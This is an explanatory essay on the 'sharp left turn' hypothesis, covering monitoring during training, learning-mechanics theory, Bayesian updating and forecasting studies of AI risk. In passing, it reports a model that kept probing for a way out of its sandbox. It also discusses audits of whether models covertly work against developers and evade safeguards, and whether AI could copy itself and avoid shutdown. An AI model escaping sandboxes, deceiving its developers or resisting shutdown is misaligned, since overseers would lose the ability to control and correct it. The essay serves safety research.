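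One observation resembles a small part of what Soares describes. OpenAI reported in July that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox. A newer model, which could work towards a goal for much longer, often kept trying and looked for a way out. The earlier models' restraint may have come partly from giving up easily, in which case it was bound to weaken as models became more persistent. But the change involved only one kind of restraint and one new ability, and OpenAI noticed it while the model was still in internal use.

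### What would make a timely response more or less likely

The best evidence would come from unannounced drills. An outside team could secretly alter a model partway through a training run so that it misbehaved in a way the laboratory had never seen, then record how long the staff took to stop it. If the staff stopped most of these models within hours, a timely response would look considerably more likely. If they usually caught familiar kinds of misbehavior but took weeks to find anything new, the laboratory's success in its own tests would be only weak evidence that it would respond in time.

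OpenAI has now agreed to something less demanding. ITPro reports that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine monitoring during the largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material. Even so, an outside report that a safeguard had caught a problem nobody had planned for would be much more useful than another estimate of what current monitors would have done in July.

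People would have more reason for confidence if someone proved that, in networks trained by gradient descent, a broad change in behaviour must follow a slower internal change. Researchers would have to be able to measure that internal change without knowing the new behaviour in advance, and early enough to act. A proof that large networks can change behaviour this broadly without any such sign would make monitoring during training much less reassuring, and would strengthen the case for pausing training at regular intervals to test the model.

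A successful repair would be more likely if automated researchers could fix a failure they had no benchmark for, in a model that scored far above them on the Epoch index, and the repair lasted as the model became more capable. It would be less likely if repairs kept wearing off during later training, or if each new generation of models took longer to repair than the last while the time between generations shrank.

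## Weighing a new advance step by step

A new result usually bears on only one or two parts of the sharp left turn hypothesis, and it often comes from systems much simpler than the ones people worry about. A reader can allow for both problems by working through five steps:

1. Grade the theory behind the result.
2. Decide which part of the hypothesis it bears on.
3. Write down how probable the result would be if that part were true, and how probable if it were false.
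4. Allow for the chance that the theory doesn't apply to the systems in question.
5. Recalculate the overall probability.

### Grading a theory

Four questions are enough to give a new theory a rough grade. Does it apply to networks as developers actually train them? Did it predict results before anyone measured them? Does it address goals, or only loss? Where does it stop holding?

Learning mechanics is a good theory to practise on, because its supporters are ambitious but candid about the gaps. Simon and colleagues proposed the name in April 2026 for a mathematical theory of how neural networks change during training. In their comparison with physics, a network moves through the space of possible parameter settings much as an object moves through ordinary space, with gradients in the role of forces. They don't claim to have the finished theory. They argue that one is emerging, and they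 offer five kinds of evidence:

- Mathematicians can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks become easier to analyse in certain limits, for example when they are infinitely wide.
- Simple laws, including scaling laws, describe large-scale quantities such as the average loss.
- Researchers can work out how to set some hyperparameters, which are numbers that developers choose before training, such as the size of each step.
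- Networks with different designs and data often develop similar behaviour and similar internal representations.

The exact solutions mostly describe networks that nobody would use. A deep linear network, for example, has many layers but can represent only straight-line relationships. Solvable cases can also be misleading. With one common way of scaling the starting parameters, an infinitely wide network's parameters barely move during training, although its output changes a great deal. Researchers call such networks lazy and can predict their performance accurately. But unlike ordinary networks, lazy networks don't develop new internal representations. With a different scaling, called rich, wide networks do develop them. So a theorem about "wide neural networks" that holds for lazy networks may not hold for rich ones.

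A theory may also apply to one stage of training but not another. Some recent evidence suggests that language models are nearly lazy during fine-tuning. Developers add much of a model's good behaviour at that stage, so a theorem about lazy networks might be more relevant to alignment than to skill.

Learning mechanics does better on prediction. Suppose a network is near the bottom of a valley in the loss, where the curvature is λ, and gradient descent uses a step size of η. Each step multiplies the network's distance from the bottom by

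$$1 - \eta\lambda$$

With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so the network overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. With a curvature of 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and each overshoot is larger than the last. The boundary between these two cases is a curvature of 2/η, which is 200 here. In experiments where every step uses the whole training set, the loss's sharpest curvature typically climbs to about this value and stays there.

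Researchers discovered this plateau before they could explain it, and explaining a known result is weaker evidence for a theory than predicting a new one. But they have since found equations that closely match the whole path of training in realistic networks. Theorists also worked out how the step size should change with a network's width, which lets developers tune a small network and use the same basic setting on a large one. Theorists still can't reliably predict the exponents in scaling laws from the data and the network's design.

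The theory is much less useful for understanding goals. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They say that learning mechanics is the furthest of these from psychology. They want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. A theory could meet all seven standards without describing a network's goals.

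It also aims to predict average behaviour accurately rather than to guarantee anything about the worst case. That is sensible for a young science, but a sharp left turn might need to happen only once to matter. A theory that correctly described 999 training runs out of 1,000 could still miss the run in which it happened.

Their claims about safety are fairly modest. They think a theory would help regulators by identifying the important variables in a large model, and would give interpretability a firmer basis. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's activations. Wang's group relied on this assumption when they found the toxic persona, so if a theorem showed where it fails, we would know when not to trust an alarm based on that feature.

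One of the seven standards is humility about where the theory stops holding, and Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small or specially constructed networks. One of its guiding ideas is that real networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones. They say this idea would be refuted if being finite gave networks a general benefit that they couldn't get any other way.

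### Whether such a theory is possible

Many researchers doubt that anyone will find a mathematical theory of deep learning, because people have already tried for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that modern networks have given theorists far more to measure, that the field has grown, and that major sciences usually took decades too. This is a fair defence of the project, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the theory soon. Simon and colleagues hope to see ten open problems solved within a decade, while AI time horizons have been doubling every few months.

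Others object that large language models are too complicated to explain from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that this will take a long time, but they think theories of small pieces can be useful before anyone explains the whole. The rules for choosing step sizes support this view. Simon and colleagues also accept that a theory of learning needs a theory of data. This is especially important for alignment if Pope is right about how much a model's values depend on its data.

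Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs in understanding AI are more likely to come from human experts working with AI, although some people expect AI to understand itself before humans do. They also think people will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI at all. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts make their forecast look less secure, but their point about oversight still holds.

Three of the ten open problems bear on a sharp left turn. One is whether training favours solutions that are simple in some precise sense, which could help determine whether training produces honesty or a desire to please. Another is how to define a network's features mathematically. The third is how similar the representations in different networks are, which matters for Wentworth's natural abstractions. Recent work has found that the apparent similarity depends crucially on how researchers measure it.

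### Putting numbers on the claim

Suppose a reader starts with the probabilities below. They are only illustrative, and each one assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| General intelligence has a simple core that training can reach | 0.6 |
| Abilities jump abruptly in many domains | 0.4 |
| Alignment fails to carry over | 0.5 |
| People don't respond in time | 0.5 |

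Multiplying the first three numbers gives 0.12, the chance of a sharp left turn by this route. Including the fourth gives 0.06, the chance that such a turn happens and people fail to stop it.

Results about learning without trainers bear mainly on whether an abrupt jump happens, because Byrnes's full loop is one way to produce it. Results about how consistent goals are and how far they generalise bear on whether alignment fails. If a reader can't say which row a result belongs to, the result shouldn't change the estimate yet.

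Now suppose researchers use a new theory of how training shapes goals to design an experiment. They plan to raise a model's abilities in several jumps and check after each one whether it still reports its results honestly. Assuming the theory is right, our reader gives the model a 20% chance of staying honest throughout if alignment would fail in a sharp left turn, and a 60% chance if alignment would carry over. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the model stays honest throughout, the ratio for the claim that alignment would fail is therefore 1/3.

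To update a probability p, the reader converts it to odds and multiplies by this ratio:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

The odds that alignment fails start at 1 to 1. If the model stays honest, they become 1 to 3, so the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

The reader should write down the likelihoods before seeing the result, because it is easy to believe afterwards that one expected it. This also shows what the opposite result would mean. The model had an 80% chance of failing at some point if alignment fails in a sharp left turn, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Finding that the model is dishonest should therefore raise the probability that alignment fails in a sharp left turn from 0.5 to about 0.67.

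Soares might well object to the 20%, since he expects models to behave well before a sharp left turn. If he put it at 55%, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.92, and observing an honest model would lower the probability only to 0.48. He and our reader could then argue about whether the experiment would reveal a hidden failure, which is much more manageable than arguing about whether the result "supports" the hypothesis.

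### Allowing for the theory to be wrong

Our reader has read about lazy networks and gives the new theory only a 70% chance of applying to frontier models. If it doesn't apply, the result says nothing either way and the probability stays at 0.5. The new estimate is the weighted average:

$$0.7 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.325$$

The overall probability becomes 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.325 × 0.5, or 0.039.

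The 70% should be the reader's trust in the theory after seeing the result. In our example, the result was 40% likely on average if the theory applies. If it was also 40% likely otherwise, trust in the theory doesn't change. But suppose models nearly always stay honest in experiments like this for some unrelated reason, so an honest result was 80% likely if the theory doesn't apply. The honest result should then lower the reader's trust to about 54%, and the estimate falls only to about 0.37.

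Limited trust in the theory also limits how low the estimate can go. Even if the theory implied that alignment couldn't fail, a reader who trusted it at 70% would still put the probability of failure at 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. Past a certain point, a stronger theorem about idealised networks is less useful than evidence that real networks meet its assumptions.

A later finding could push the total back up. Suppose someone proves that networks of a certain kind can change their behaviour broadly with no earlier internal sign. Our reader thinks this finding is three times as likely if people would fail to respond in time than if they would succeed. That would raise the last probability, that people fail to respond in time, from 0.5 to 0.75. If the reader is only 60% confident that the proof covers frontier models, the probability rises to 0.65 instead.

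| | Core | Abrupt jump | Alignment fails | No timely response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.060 |
| After the honesty experiment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.325 | 0.5 | 0.039 |
| After the proof about warning signs | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.325 | 0.65 | 0.051 |

Neither finding changes the total by much more than two percentage points. The estimate is far less precise than the last column suggests, but the direction and rough size of each change are still useful.

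### Common mistakes

The claims are not independent, so the probability of each one depends on whether the earlier ones are true. The last row, for example, concerns failures that follow an abrupt jump, which people are much less likely to catch than failures in general. Perhaps people respond in time to 80% of all alignment failures, because most develop slowly. Using the remaining 20% in the last row would wrongly give a total of 0.024 instead of 0.06.

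Dividing an event into many stages can make almost anything look improbable, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People give each stage a moderate probability and multiply these to get a tiny number. They often forget that if the early stages happen, the world is probably different from what they expected, which may make the later stages more likely. They may also be reluctant to call any stage nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 0.8 will give any eight-stage story a probability of at most 17%, while 0.95 per stage would give 66%.

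A low product can still be correct, because a story with several uncertain steps is less likely than any one of them. A vivid story can seem more probable than it is if nobody separates the steps. Someone who objects to a low total should say which stage should have a higher probability, or which other route the breakdown leaves out. It is also useful to divide the same event in two different ways and compare the results. If four stages give 6% and eight give 0.5%, the reader has probably set some of the eight probabilities too low.

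Another mistake is to count one result twice. Suppose programming, biology and negotiation all improve sharply between two saved copies of a model. Our reader considers this 60% likely if there is a core and abilities jump, and 20% likely otherwise. The combination of core and jump started at 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so its new probability is

$$\frac{0.24 \times 0.6}{0.24 \times 0.6 + 0.76 \times 0.2} \approx 0.49$$

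Applying the ratio of 3 to the core and then again to the jump counts the same evidence twice and gives about 0.55. The new result also gives no reason to raise the probability that alignment fails, because that row already assumes a jump. Separate papers can lead to double counting too, since two analyses of the same model are often closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

Finally, AI could cause a disaster without an abrupt jump, which people may forget, so we can add two other routes to our reader's estimate. If there is a core but abilities grow gradually, suppose alignment fails with probability 0.3 and people fail to respond with probability 0.2. If there is no core, suppose both probabilities are 0.2. The combined risk is then about 0.098, of which the sharp left turn contributes 0.06. A finding that halves the chance of an abrupt jump would halve that contribution to 0.03, but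 it would also make gradual growth more likely, so the combined risk would fall only to about 0.075.

### When understanding intelligence changes the outcome

A theory of intelligence can also help people build more intelligent systems. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to make training faster and cheaper, and theory has already inspired some of the algorithms developers use to adjust a network's parameters. They compare this with aerodynamics, which explained flight and led to better aircraft. Soares thinks people probably have to master the science of general intelligence before they work much with general intelligences. If he is right, the knowledge needed to align such a system may be hard to separate from the knowledge needed to build one.

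We can separate these effects by first imagining that nobody can use the result. Suppose a mathematician proves that every efficient learner in a realistic class of environments uses the same compact method, but keeps the proof private. On learning that the proof exists, our reader, starting again from a total of 0.06, might raise the probability of a core from 0.6 to 0.75. The total would then rise to 0.075. This change comes entirely from evidence, since the proof hasn't altered what anyone will build.

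If the mathematician then publishes, a laboratory might turn the proof into a better learning algorithm, which could raise the chance of an abrupt jump from 0.4 to 0.6. The proof might also help people recognise the method forming inside a network, and so lower the chance that they respond too late from 0.5 to 0.4. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.09. Half of the rise from 0.06 comes from what the proof shows and half from what people do with it.

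Keeping an advance secret could prevent only the part of the rise in estimated risk that comes from people using it. Publication doesn't affect whether intelligence has a core, but people can still influence how they train their systems and how closely they monitor them. The evidence an advance provides and its practical effects can also point in opposite directions. An optimiser that learned more smoothly might be evidence against abrupt jumps, yet its efficiency could bring dangerous capabilities years closer.

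### What happened when forecasters tried

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to find out what would change people's minds about AI risk. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting short-term events, had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

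FRI followed this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight-week project, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in the spring of 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and looked for questions, mostly answerable by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates.

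| | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Only part of the small change in estimates came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor understanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

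One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment. So a new theorem would probably change the two groups' views by very different amounts, even if everyone accepted the proof.

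The groups were closer on longer-term and broader harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a huge fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. A single experiment on a neural network is unlikely to overturn either starting point.

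*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) examines which questions would be most informative about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 24 people about events that would change their estimate of that chance. A conditional tree starts with the estimate and branches at each event, showing how the estimate would change if the event happened and if it didn't. The team turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, then had eight superforecasters judge them.

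Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which depends on both how likely an event is and how much it would change someone's mind. In one of their examples, a person starts with an estimate of 25%. If an event with a 20% chance of happening occurs, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Learning whether the event happens would resolve about 5% of this person's uncertainty, even though its occurrence would cut the estimate by three quarters.

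Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. This result is encouraging but fragile. One superforecaster saw only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like banking or voting by 2030, but said that if this happened, their estimate of the chance of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. That one answer largely accounts for the question's high average score.

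The study also shows why people have to supply their own likelihoods when they update. If no system by 2070 were both generally capable and demonstrably aligned, experts would on average multiply their estimated probability of extinction by 1.5, while superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this as a sign that very capable AI hadn't arrived.

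Thinking through combinations of events may itself change an estimate. The superforecasters' average estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.25% in the main survey, but 0.94% in a later survey about 16 scenarios. Two of the seven who answered had raised their estimates about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the exercise or news between the surveys caused the change. Either way, someone who breaks a claim into parts should compare the result with their original estimate.

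Experience in other fields gives modest hope for this approach. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participating scholars reported a change of belief and 24% reported none, while 41% said it was complicated. Many came away with a clearer idea of when each theory held. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from such a collaboration, warns that an experiment for which every theory makes a prediction may test something that isn't central to any of them. The debate over the sharp left turn has the same problem. Soares and his critics could easily agree on a test of current models, but only because Soares doesn't think current models can settle the question.

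### Whether anyone has forecast a sharp left turn

Nobody could score Soares's prediction, because it has no date, probability or measurable threshold. The FRI studies contain probabilities, but for extinction or collapse, which AI could cause without a sharp left turn. A sharp left turn could also happen without causing either, so these probabilities put neither an upper nor a lower limit on its likelihood. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a public series of ten questions linked to FRI's study of AI risk, and the answers may eventually show whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

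A credible forecast must specify both a jump in capability and a failure of alignment. For example, someone might give a 5% chance that, before 2030, a model gains 15 points on the Epoch index within a month, improves on most of the component tests, and reports honestly on less than half of the tasks it completes, when its predecessor did so on at least 90%. Forecasters would also need to agree on the tests in advance and appoint an outside group to run them, so that those who gave different probabilities could later tell whose forecast was closer.
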